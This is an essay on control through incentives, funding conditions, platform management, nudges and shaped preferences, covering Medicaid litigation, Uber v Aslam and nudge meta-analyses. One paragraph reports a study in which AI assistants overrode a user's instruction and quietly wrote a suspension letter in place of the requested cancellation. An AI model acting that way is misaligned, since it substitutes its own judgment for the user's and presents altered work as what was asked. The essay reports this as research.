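In *Strings Attached* (2011), the political theorist Ruth Grant argues that incentives are a form of power, because people use them to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. She concludes that incentives need a justification even when everyone is free to refuse them, so it isn't enough to ask whether they are coercive.

A mayor might offer 50 coins of public money to any household that takes down a rival's campaign posters. No household is worse off on any of these baselines, even if it refuses, but the mayor is still abusing his office. Grant asks whether an incentive serves a legitimate purpose, whether people can respond to it voluntarily, and how it affects the character of those involved. Paying children to read has a good purpose, and they can refuse, but it may teach them that reading is something you do for money.

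Grant seems right that a payment can be wrong without being coercive. But her tests are about whether someone should use a power, not how much they control. If the mayor offered one coin, he would abuse his office just as much, but he would probably get very few posters taken down.

### Highway money and Medicaid

American judges have had to distinguish offers from coercion because the constitution limits what Congress can order states to do, but lets it attach conditions to the money it gives them. In 1984 Congress told the transport secretary to withhold some highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued.

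In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that conditions on funding must, among other things, be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, and that the pressure on states must not become compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose 5% of certain highway funds, less than half of one percent of its budget, which the Court considered mild. The Court did not suggest what percentage would have been too much, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)* notes.

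The Court found compulsion 25 years later, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid, a health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded it to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 138% of the poverty level. A state that refused the expansion could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for people it already covered. This was over 10% of a typical state's budget, at least twenty times the share South Dakota had stood to lose. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". Seven of the nine justices found it coercive, and the Court let states refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds.

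The Act in the same case also required most people to buy health insurance or make a payment with their taxes. Roberts held that Congress's power over commerce didn't let it order people to buy insurance, but that it could tax those who went without. He pointed out that the payment would usually be far less than the price of insurance, and that people who paid it had broken no law. He therefore treated the payment as modest enough to leave people a choice, unlike the ruinous charge the states faced.

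Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, dissented on Medicaid. She argued that states had no right to future Medicaid money, because Congress had reserved the power to change the programme when it created it. Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then offered states a bigger version to accept or refuse, so she saw no reason to require repeal before expansion. She also asked how judges would recognise compulsion in future. They might count the dollars at stake or the share of a state's budget, but states' budgets differ, and some states could replace lost money more easily by raising taxes.

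Roberts's baseline was the funding that states usually got, and by that standard Congress was threatening them. Ginsburg's was what Congress owed them, which in her view was nothing, so by her standard it was making an offer. Nozick's rule favours Roberts, because the states, like the addict and unlike the slave, preferred the usual arrangement.

Ginsburg's point about repeal shows a weakness in using what is usual to tell threats from offers. A controller that is able to wait can stop a payment, let people get used to living without it, and then offer it again on new terms. What would have been a threat now counts as an offer, although people face the same choice. Congress would find this difficult because its members would have to answer to voters who had lost their insurance in the meantime. What is usual therefore protects people only to the extent that the controller finds it hard to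 change.

### What states did without the threat

Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia expanded Medicaid on 1 January 2014, according to *Status of State Action on the Medicaid Expansion Decision* (2026), a table kept by the health policy research organisation KFF. Two more states joined that year and fourteen have joined since, most recently North Carolina in December 2023. Ten states still decline to expand it: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Wisconsin and Wyoming.

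The states that have not adopted the Medicaid expansion are turning down generous federal funding. KFF's *What the Recent Elections and an Evolving Federal Policy Landscape Could Mean* (2026) reports that the federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering people through the expansion, compared with between 50% and 77% for other Medicaid patients in these states. The threat to take away a state's existing Medicaid money would have mattered more than this offer. Suppose a state gets $100 of Medicaid money, the expansion would add $18, and the state's leaders dislike the expansion as much as they would dislike losing $30. They will turn down the $18, but they would accept the expansion if refusing it meant losing $118.

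The threat would probably have made the ten states that still refuse join, and made the sixteen that joined late join sooner. It would probably have made little difference in the places that began on the first day. This is a guess, and a state might have refused anyway, expecting Congress to back down because cutting off every Medicaid patient in Texas would have been hard to defend.

Every state had a drinking age of 21 by 1988, although the Court had described the pressure from the drinking-age law as mild. By contrast, ten states have still not accepted the 90% subsidy after more than twelve years. Public anger about drunk driving, among other things, also pushed states towards a higher drinking age. Still, a small penalty can control what someone does if they don't care much about the alternative, so a controller can get its way with pressure that falls far short of compulsion.

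Removing the threat gave the choice to state governments, not to their residents. KFF estimates that 2.6 million uninsured adults could become eligible if the ten remaining states expanded Medicaid. Seven states adopted the expansion through ballot initiatives, so voters in at least those states wanted an expansion that their legislatures hadn't passed.

Some states have made their Medicaid expansion depend on how much the federal government pays. Mother Jones' *Red states are prepping more Medicaid cuts if Republicans keep Congress* (2026) counts ten states with "trigger laws" that would end the expansion if the federal share fell, and KFF's table lists thirteen. These laws protect state budgets and may deter Congress from a cut. They also make states' responses much easier to predict. In most of the ten states, Congress could end the expansion by lowering its share to 89%, without any debate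 in the state legislature. South Dakotans voted on such a trigger in November 2026, and about 56% rejected it, according to Black Book Research's *Midterm 2026 Healthcare Ballot Results and Impacts Across 13 States* (2026).

### Disaster money and immigration

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security told states that they would have to help enforce federal immigration law if they wanted any of its grants. The grants total about $2 billion a year and help pay for services such as emergency management, dam safety and port security. Even the acting head of the federal disaster agency had advised exempting disaster grants and fire departments. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued. In *State of Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2025), William Smith, a federal judge in Rhode Island, ruled in their favour, finding the conditions ambiguous, unrelated to the purposes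 of the grants, and coercive.

The finding of coercion makes the test harder to apply. American states together spend well over $2 trillion a year, so $2 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of their spending, a smaller share than South Dakota stood to lose in 1987. Smith emphasised that the states had already committed their budgets and had "no meaningful choice". He had a point, because an average is a poor guide to what a state loses in the year a hurricane hits it. But if such a small share can be coercive, judges have to weigh how badly a state needs the money and whether it can find a substitute, and Ginsburg had warned that they would struggle to do this consistently. The government appealed in November 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* lists the appeal as pending at the end of January 2026.

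Smith's other findings may matter more for control. If conditions must relate to the grant, a government can't use money for dams to buy police work. Without that limit, a government that funds a hundred things can use all of them as leverage to get something unrelated, and each new grant gives it more leverage.

The ambiguity is a worse problem. One immigration condition required states to "honor requests for cooperation", such as joint operations and short-term detentions. A state that accepted it would have been promising to carry out requests that federal officials hadn't yet made, whereas South Dakota knew exactly what it was giving up for its highway money when it raised its drinking age.

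## Setting the terms of work on digital platforms

The states that sued over the immigration conditions didn't want to promise help with requests that nobody had made yet. Most employees have made a similar promise. A kitchen assistant agrees to do what the head chef asks, within limits, before either knows what that will be. A plumber hired to mend a tap agrees only to mend it, and decides how. English judges used this difference to distinguish servants from independent contractors. In *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), one judge described a servant as someone whose master can command how he does his work.

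Whether an employer gives commands is a poor test of employment when workers know more than their employers. A circus owner, for example, can't tell an acrobat how to somersault. In *Zuijs v Wirth Brothers* (1955), the High Court of Australia still held that an acrobat was the circus's employee, because the circus had the authority to give him orders where there was scope for them, even if only about incidental matters.

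Companies that offer work through an app can control the conditions of that work while giving few orders. Uber never tells its drivers to come to work, but it has set their fares, decided who may use the app, and used passengers' ratings to decide who may stay on it.

### Uber v Aslam

In the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), Yaseen Aslam, James Farrar and other drivers claimed the minimum wage and paid leave. British law gives these rights to employees and to "workers", people who are not employees but personally do work for someone other than a client or customer of their own business. Uber argued that its drivers worked for themselves and that it was only their booking agent. All six judges sided with the drivers.

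Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, started from the law's purpose. Parliament wanted to protect people whose subordinate and dependent position exposes them to low pay and long hours. Employers put people in that position by controlling their pay and working conditions. The more of this control a firm has, the stronger the case for calling someone a worker, so control over conditions can count in law as control over the work.

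Leggatt emphasised five findings about how Uber operated in 2016. A hypothetical driver, Sam, logged on at Paddington one evening that year, hoping to earn more than the day before and to finish near his home in Croydon.

Sam couldn't raise his prices, because Uber calculated the fare and forbade him to charge more. He could charge less, but only at his own expense. With the 20% fee that Aslam and Farrar paid, he kept £16 of a £20 fare. If he charged £18, Uber still took £4, and he kept £14. A lower price wouldn't have brought him more customers, since passengers didn't choose their driver.

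The driver couldn't negotiate better terms, because Uber's lawyers had written the contract and he had to accept it before he could log on. In one clause he agreed that Uber didn't direct or control him. The court held such clauses void because, Leggatt reasoned, Uber could otherwise have decided for itself whether laws protecting workers applied to its drivers.

When a request came in, Sam had ten seconds to accept it. The app showed him the passenger's first name and rating, but he didn't learn the destination until the pick-up. If his acceptance rate fell below 80%, he got warnings. If he then declined three trips in a row, the app logged him off for ten minutes, which Uber called a penalty in an internal document.

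Hiding the destination made the penalty much more effective. Suppose one request in five would have taken Sam the wrong way. If he had known which ones, he could have declined them all and still accepted 80%. Since he didn't know, even if he declined one request in five at random, a fifth of the trips he accepted would still go the wrong way. Cancelling at the pick-up was risky too, because Uber had similar penalties for cancellations.

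Uber also checked the make, age and condition of Sam's car, and the app planned his route. He could go another way, but he might lose part of the fare if the passenger complained. After each trip, the passenger could rate him from one to five stars. Once he had done 200 trips, Uber would warn him if his average was below 4.4 and eventually remove him if it didn't improve. If every passenger gave either five stars or one, he needed five stars from at least 85% of them to average 4.4.

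Leggatt noted that platforms typically show ratings to customers to help them choose. Uber instead used ratings to manage drivers and decide whom to drop, which he called "a classic form of subordination". This needs few supervisors because passengers monitor the drivers. Sam had reason to do whatever passengers might like, even if no one told him to.

Sam also could not build up regular customers. Uber hid phone numbers and forbade drivers to contact passengers after a trip, except to return lost property, so a passenger who had enjoyed the ride could only go back to Uber.

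Leggatt concluded that drivers could in practice earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's standards. He contrasted them with hotels that take bookings through a website. Such a hotel sets its own prices, decides what kind of stay to offer and can deal with its guests directly next time, so it runs its own business.

Uber still couldn't make Sam log on, or be sure that he would accept a particular trip. But a request he declined went to the next closest driver, so Uber could be fairly confident that someone would collect the passenger. This is aggregate control, and it allowed Uber to let any one driver refuse. Once Sam had accepted a trip, though, Uber and the passenger together largely decided where he went, by what route and for how much.

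Uber responded that the ruling concerned a small group of drivers who used the app in 2016. It also said that drivers now have full transparency about the price and destination of their trips, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*. If so, Sam could now at least refuse trips that would take him away from home when he wants to head back.

### What choosing one's hours is worth

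Leggatt accepted that drivers had a good deal of independence, because they chose when, where and how much to work. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimated what drivers gain from choosing their hours.

Researchers used data on when Uber drivers worked and what they earned each hour to estimate their reservation wages, the lowest pay for which a driver would work a given hour. If a driver works on Tuesday evenings but not on Wednesday evenings, and the pay is the same, his reservation wage is presumably higher on Wednesdays. The researchers can use many such choices to estimate how reservation wages vary from hour to hour, and then calculate how drivers would fare if they couldn't choose their hours so freely.

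Suppose Sam earns £15 an hour from driving, after costs. His reservation wages for four successive hours are £8, £11, £22 and £13. The third is high because he would have to pay someone to fetch his daughter. If he can log off for that hour, his surplus (his earnings above his reservation wages) is £7 + £4 + £2, or £13. A fixed four-hour shift would give him a surplus of only £6, because he would lose £7 on the third hour. If his reservation wage for that hour were £30, the shift would leave him £2 worse off than not working, and he would turn it down.

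Chen and colleagues found that drivers earned more than twice the surplus they would in less flexible arrangements. If they lost that flexibility but kept the same wages, they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds.

This is good evidence that these drivers care a lot about choosing their hours. But the comparison holds wages constant, and a job with fixed shifts might pay more. The drivers had also chosen to work for Uber, so they probably value flexibility more than most people do. Uber supplied the data, although Chen and colleagues disclose that it could review the paper only to check how they represented confidential information.

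A driver can also have a large surplus because his alternatives are bad. Suppose Sam's reservation wage in the fourth hour is £13 because he could earn that much in a bar, and then the bar closes. He would now drive for anything above £5, so his surplus for that hour rises from £2 to £10, even though Uber pays him no more than before and he has lost an option.

The study doesn't count against the ruling, because it measures the value of choosing when to log on, while the court was mostly concerned with what drivers could do once they had logged on. The court accepted that casual waiters and fruit pickers, who may be free to turn down work, can still be workers or even employees while they are doing it. The law therefore allows Sam to have both flexible hours and the minimum wage. The two may still conflict in practice, because a firm that has to pay drivers while they wait has a reason to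 limit how many can log on.

### The Platform Work Directive

Aslam and Farrar waited more than four years after their first hearing for the final ruling. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, aims to make claims like theirs easier. If the facts indicate "direction and control", the law presumes that the platform employs the person, and the platform must prove otherwise.

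Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that how the work is done, including any automated monitoring, matters more than how the contract describes it. But what counts as direction and control depends on national law, collective agreements and European case law, so the same platform may be found to employ its couriers in one country but not in another. For contracts already in place on 2 December 2026, the presumption of employment applies only from that date.

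The directive also regulates algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. It bans firing by algorithm, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), and requires platforms to explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate people. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* adds that people can contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them. Someone in Sam's position could ask a person to consider why his rating had fallen to 4.3. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

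Other rules bar platforms from monitoring private conversations, tracking people who are off duty or predicting whether they will join a union. These limits on information reduce a platform's control without changing its formal powers. For example, a platform can't quietly send fewer jobs to likely union members if it can't identify them.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Human Rights Watch reported in late November that eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can take late states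 to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

A national law passed to implement the directive might not help workers, either. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warns that Czechia may use the change to weaken protection in other sectors.

### The American rule

American federal wage law distinguishes people who depend economically on an employer for work from people who are in business for themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Rule* (2026), announced on 19 November, changes how the department makes this distinction. It replaces a 2024 rule and largely restores one from 2021. Crowell & Moring's *Back To Basics* (2026) gives the new rule's effective date as 22 January 2027. Until then, the 2024 rule still applies in private lawsuits, although the department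 has stopped using it in its own investigations. The new rule doesn't bind the courts or override state laws.

The US Department of Labor's new independent contractor rule gives most weight to control over the work and to the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026) explains that the opportunity factor favours employee status if a person can affect their earnings only "by working more hours or faster". Leggatt found nearly the same about Uber's drivers.

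The department illustrates the control factor with a food delivery platform that withholds expected delivery times, order sizes and minimum pay, and penalises workers for declining orders. These practices effectively stop workers from using rival apps and point towards employment. The factor points towards contracting if a platform discloses pay upfront and lets workers set their schedules, decline orders without penalty and work for competitors. That remains true even if the platform tracks their location and deactivates workers who repeatedly cancel deliveries they have accepted.

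The London drivers of 2016 would probably have had a decent case under this rule, though their freedom to work for rivals would have counted against them. Drivers who can see a trip's price and destination and decline it without penalty would have a weaker case.

### What the legal tests count

The American rule gives actual practice more weight than what a contract allows. According to Brightmine's *DOL Proposes New(ish) Independent Contractor Rule*, under the version proposed in February, a business's authority to discipline a worker wouldn't weigh heavily against treating the worker as a contractor if the business never used it. In the acrobat's case, however, the authority itself was the deciding factor.

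Counting every power a firm reserves can exaggerate its control, because contracts contain many powers that nobody would think of using. But counting only the powers a firm uses can miss the most effective threats. If every driver accepted every trip for fear of the ten-minute penalty, an investigator who looked only for penalties would find none. The investigator would also need to ask why nobody declines. Even a power that changes nobody's behaviour leaves people subject to someone else's will, and some philosophers object to this as domination.

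Leggatt also considered drivers' practical alternatives. He found it hard to decide whether a driver waiting for a request from Uber is working for Uber, since the driver might be waiting for requests from a rival at the same time. He held that this depended on whether drivers could in practice make themselves available to other operators. The tribunal had no evidence that any other such app operated in London in 2016, so it was entitled to count the waiting as working time. If Uber had had a serious rival in the city, the tribunal might have had to decide differently, even if Uber's rules were unchanged.

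A worker's alternatives seem to be the best guide to how far a platform's conditions determine what he does. A ten-minute penalty matters little to Sam if he can spend those minutes working through another app, and a good deal more if he can't. A rival app helps him only if its terms are different and he can switch without losing too much. If every app hides the destination and pays the same fares, Sam can change companies every evening and still not know whether his next trip will take him towards Croydon.

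## Defaults and presentation

Suppose Sam's app had accepted every trip for him unless he tapped "decline" within ten seconds. He would have had the same requests, the same fares and the same right to refuse, but would probably have driven more trips. This would have been a change in choice architecture, the way a controller orders, describes and presets options without removing any or changing their prices much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is any feature of the choice architecture that changes people's behaviour in a predictable way. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) gives the examples of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, reminders to book a dental check-up, and a law that makes everyone an organ donor unless they opt out.

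The organ donor law sets a default, which is what happens to people who do nothing.

### Why people keep the default

The best-known study of defaults is Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). A large American company had left new employees to sign up themselves for its 401(k), a pension plan that workers pay into from their wages. It then began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. Under the new policy, 86% of new employees took part, compared with 49% of those who had joined in the year before the change. Many also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had preset, a combination that few earlier employees had picked.

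Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia. Filling in a form is a nuisance and easy to put off. Inertia therefore helps whoever sets the default, whatever the default is, unless it is bad enough to make the form worth filling in.

They also found that employees took the default as investment advice from the company. Implied advice gives the company less control than inertia does, because it depends on employees trusting the company. Employees who think their employer chose the fund to save itself money have no reason to follow the advice.

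A default can also change what counts as a loss. Suppose a new employee values $60 of pension and $60 of take-home pay equally, but feels any loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. If she has to sign up, joining means losing $60 of pay, which feels like $120, to gain $60 of pension, so she stays out. If the company has already enrolled her, leaving means losing $60 of pension, which also feels like $120, to gain $60 of pay, so she stays in. She thinks carefully and does what she prefers both times, yet the company has determined the result by choosing the default.

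### Joining a pension and saving more

An employer can use a default to do a great deal to get staff to join a pension, but much less to increase the money they retire with. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises a worker's contribution rate over time unless they opt out), or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before.

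Earlier methods would have suggested that these policies raised long-run saving by an average of 2.6% of income, but Choi and colleagues estimated 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Part of the gap closes because employees whose firms don't enrol them join later on their own, and then raise their contributions faster than automatically enrolled employees. Many people also refuse scheduled increases in their contributions. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% the third. Others leave their jobs before they have worked long enough to keep all of their employer's contributions. And when people change jobs, they take out 42% of their pension savings as cash.

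Nine firms is a small sample, and the long-run figure assumes that people who leave behave the same way in every later job. When Choi and colleagues assumed that more people accept escalation, the average effect at the five firms with escalation rose by only 0.4% of income and remained well below the older estimates.

The company's default settles one step, but not the many that the employee takes afterward. Choi and colleagues suggest making savings from old jobs harder to withdraw. That might well work, but it would work by limiting people's options, which choice architecture is supposed to leave unchanged.

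### The dispute over averages

Pension defaults have unusually large effects, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of *d* = 0.43. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the calories people eat at lunch have a standard deviation of 200, an effect of 0.43 is a difference of 86 calories.

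Published studies may overstate the effect, though. Suppose twenty teams test a poster that has no effect on salad sales. Sales will rise in some cafeterias and fall in others by chance, and if only the teams that saw a rise publish, the poster will seem to work. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data using models of how such selection might have worked, giving most weight to those that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% probability of lying between 0 and 0.14.

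The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is a little stronger than its result. The data were about equally likely whether or not nudges had an average effect. There was strong evidence against an effect for nudges that give people information, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. Maier and colleagues also found signs that effects varied a good deal, so some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't.

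Newer work hasn't settled the matter. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants, in which the average effect was again indistinguishable from zero after correction. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post from Replication Index, objects that the corrections assume a symmetrical spread of effects. If most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, the models then imply many backfiring nudges that nobody has observed. The post estimates an average of 0.37 for positive results alone, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. The criticism is fair, but someone designing a new nudge shouldn't expect 0.37, because they don't know in advance that theirs will be one of the positive ones.

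Asking about particular kinds of nudge probably makes more sense. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, based on only 14 effects and with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00. Messages about what other people do look much weaker. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies of such messages on health, and their small average effect disappeared after correction.

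### What 1.4 points controls

To get round the problem of missing studies, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) obtained the full record of trials from two American nudge units, teams that test small changes to things like government letters and forms. The record covered 126 trials and 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reports that nudges raised take-up (the share of people who do what the nudge encourages) by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers and 1.4 in the units' trials.

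Sample size explains much of the difference. According to Dung, the academic studies averaged 484 participants and the units' trials about 10,000. A typical academic study could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points. If it tested a nudge with an effect of 1.4 points, it would usually find nothing significant, and the study might never be published. Even 1.4 may be slightly too high, since Maier and colleagues found suggestive but inconclusive evidence that the units were less likely to report results in which nudges backfired.

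The two averages can be set beside the pension default by working out what each would mean for 1,000 people. The figures assume that the arrangement doesn't put anyone off:

| Arrangement | Act either way | Act only because of it | Don't act either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment at one company | 490 | 370 | 140 |
| Average nudge in academic papers | 260 | 87 | 653 |
| Average nudge in the units' trials | 175 | 14 | 811 |

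Automatic enrolment raises the chance that a particular recruit will join the pension from 49% to 86%, which gives the employer a good deal of control over that individual. An agency has almost no control over whether a particular person answers a letter, because the average nudge raises the chance only from 17.5% to 18.9%.

The agency can still have aggregate control if it sends enough letters. With 1,000 letters, the number of replies varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 12, so the agency might not notice the extra 14. With a million letters, the standard deviation is only about 380, and the nudge brings in 14,000 more replies. But the nudge only lets the agency choose between 175,000 and 189,000 replies. If it wants half a million, it will have to try something else.

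An agency that hasn't tested its nudge may not even get a reliable increase in the behavior it wants. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled 37 studies of nudges meant to get clinicians to discuss patients' treatment goals with them. On average, the nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of a discussion, but the results expected from a further study ranged from cutting the odds by almost two-thirds to multiplying them by 47.

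The few people who respond to a nudge may not depart far from what they already wanted. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on how people regulate themselves, reports that a nudge's influence depends on whether it points to something the person already wanted. If so, nudges mostly affect people who were already close to acting, and a controller can't use them to get someone to choose an option they rank near the bottom, as it could by closing other options or paying enough. The review also reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't change how susceptible they are to it, so being open about a nudge may make it more honest without weakening it.

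### Some arrangement is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein have a well-known reply to people who find this manipulative. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and a pension plan needs a rule for people who don't return the form. They argue that since some arrangement is unavoidable, the designer might as well choose one that makes people better off.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) answered that designing an arrangement to produce a particular choice differs from merely having an arrangement. Some dish must come first, but nobody has to put the salad first so that people will eat it, let alone run trials to find the position that sells the most.

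An employer could toss a coin for each recruit to decide whether to enrol them automatically. The default would still determine whether about 37 in every 100 took part, but nobody would be choosing the result for them, as with the farmer in a drought. Or the employer could require every recruit to tick "yes" or "no" before starting work. This arrangement probably also affects how many people join, but it leaves the employer much less to decide on their behalf.

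Hausman and Welch seem right that unavoidability doesn't excuse steering, but their distinction is about whether someone uses control, not whether they have it. An employer that knows what each default does can decide whether those 37 people save, even if it leaves the form unchanged. Émile's tutor likewise kept his control while the boy dug in the mud.

Dung argues that weak nudges are still worth worrying about, because a nudge that works half as well brings half the benefit but may be just as secretive or disrespectful as a stronger one. He concedes that his argument isn't conclusive, and that on some views the wrong shrinks with the effect. It's a reasonable argument about whether governments should nudge, but like Grant's tests for incentives, it doesn't measure control.

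### Arrangements that change for each person

A printed form has the same default for everyone who receives it. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for digital systems that keep adjusting how options are presented to each person. Such a system records what someone does, rearranges that person's options based on this and on data from other people, and then records the response. A navigation app works a little like this when it immediately proposes another route after a driver ignores a suggested turn.

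Matching the message to the person could make a weak nudge much stronger. Suppose an agency has ten versions of a letter, and each version wins over 14% of people of a different type and nobody else. In a town with 100 people of each type, sending everyone the same version wins over 14 people out of 1,000, or 1.4%. If the agency knew everyone's type, it could win over 140 people with the same ten letters. So even when a nudge has a small average effect, a controller who can tell people apart may have considerable control.

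Repeating prompts could matter as much as matching them to the person. If each prompt has a 1.4% chance of getting someone to sign up, independent of the others, a hundred prompts will succeed with about three people in four. Real attempts won't be independent, since someone who has ignored fifty prompts will probably ignore the next. It's also unclear how much people differ in ways a system could learn, because researchers can't yet say with much confidence which nudges work well even on average.

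An AI assistant can also set a default by writing the first draft. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that let what they know about a user override the user's current instruction. In tests of six language models with invented conversation histories, some openly resisted the instruction, while others produced a changed version of what the user had requested. Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people whose task was to get a cancellation letter from an assistant. When the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the arrangement, 75% sent it. When it openly resisted, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent carried out the instruction.

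People may keep a draft for the same reasons they keep a pension default. Rewriting it takes effort, it looks like advice from something that knows them, and it becomes the starting point for any changes. But only 11 of those who sent the suspension letter said at the end that they had still meant to cancel, so many of the others may have come to accept suspension or not minded much. All participants also worked from the same conversation history and instruction, and people might read a letter more carefully if it ended an arrangement of their own.

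Some designers want assistants to arrange people's choices openly. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes an AI "choice architect" for augmented-reality glasses. In one example, it gently highlights recovery weeks in a person's calendar and asks them to confirm before overriding a rest day. Under the proposal, the system must make its intentions clear and let users contest or override what it does. If disclosure does little to weaken nudges, the right to override is the more important protection. But the confirmation step makes working on a rest day slightly harder than resting, and the system's designer decides how much harder.

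## Shaping what people want

Most of the limits on controllers described so far assume that people's wants stay the same. An assistant that asks for confirmation before overriding a rest day makes the day slightly easier to keep than to override, but the person may still want to work. If the assistant could make them want to rest, it wouldn't need the confirmation step. A controller who can change how a person ranks twenty ways of life can leave all twenty open, pay the person nothing, and still have them live the one they used to rank last.

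The American philosopher Robert Kane, quoted in McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, distinguished two ways of getting others to do our bidding. One is constraining control, in which we coerce or constrain people against their will. The other is covert nonconstraining control, in which we manipulate people into doing what we want while they feel that they have made up their own minds. The controller doesn't have to stop them from doing what they want, because he has already arranged for them not to want anything he would need to block.

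### The residents of Walden Two

Kane took his example from *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In the novel, the planners of a small community use rewards to condition children to want only what they can have. Frazier, the founder, says that rewards cause "no restraint and no revolt". The planners control people's motives and wishes rather than their final behaviour, so the residents do what they want. Frazier says the question of freedom never arises.

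In one scene of *Walden Two*, some children are leaving for a picnic, and a visitor named Castle asks whether the ones who stay behind feel jealous. Mrs. Nash, who looks after them, doesn't understand the question, even when he explains the word "jealous". Frazier takes her puzzlement as proof that the children seldom feel envy.

Kane accepts that people like the residents of Walden Two have many freedoms worth having, but he thinks they have no part in making their own purposes. In *Free Will*, he compares them with Martin Luther, who said when he broke with Rome that he could do no other. Kane thinks Luther could have been responsible for the break even if this was literally true, provided that he had formed his character through earlier choices that could have gone differently. The residents of Walden Two also act from settled characters, but the planners formed those characters.

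Kane uses this to argue against determinism. If people are ultimately responsible for an act only when they are responsible for whatever sufficiently explains it, they must also be responsible for whatever explains that, and so on without end. The regress stops only if some of their choices, which Kane calls self-forming actions, had no sufficient cause. But Kane doesn't think chance alone is enough. In a world where God had set every motive in advance but hands sometimes slipped, an assassin might miss the prime minister because of a twitch, but he could never choose to spare his target.

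*What's Wrong with Walden Two?* argues instead that a proper human life must stay open to reversals nobody can foresee, and so must be largely out of our own control. If only the residents need to be surprised, a lack of surprise can't be the whole problem, because the planners could hold a lottery every spring to decide who moves house and everyone would still want what the planners had taught them to want. If the planners can't foresee the reversals either, they lose some control, since they can't prepare people's wants for events they don't expect.

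### Professor Plum

In 1963, Richard Taylor imagined a physiologist who could push a button to make him will to kick, or to pull a trigger. He would then kick because he willed it, with nothing in his way, but Taylor thought this was a perfect description of a puppet. He used the example to argue against one form of compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists have since required more for freedom and responsibility than an unobstructed will.

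The philosopher Derk Pereboom designed an argument to defeat the newer versions too. His Professor Plum decides to murder Ms. White for selfish reasons and does so. Plum meets four conditions that various compatibilists have thought sufficient for freedom. He acts in character and without constraint. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He would respond to a range of other reasons if he had them, and he can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them. Pereboom then tells four stories about where Plum's selfishness comes from, which Buckareff (2025) sets out in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*:

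1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. It makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere afterwards.
3. Plum's home and community trained him rigorously to reason in the same way.
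4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

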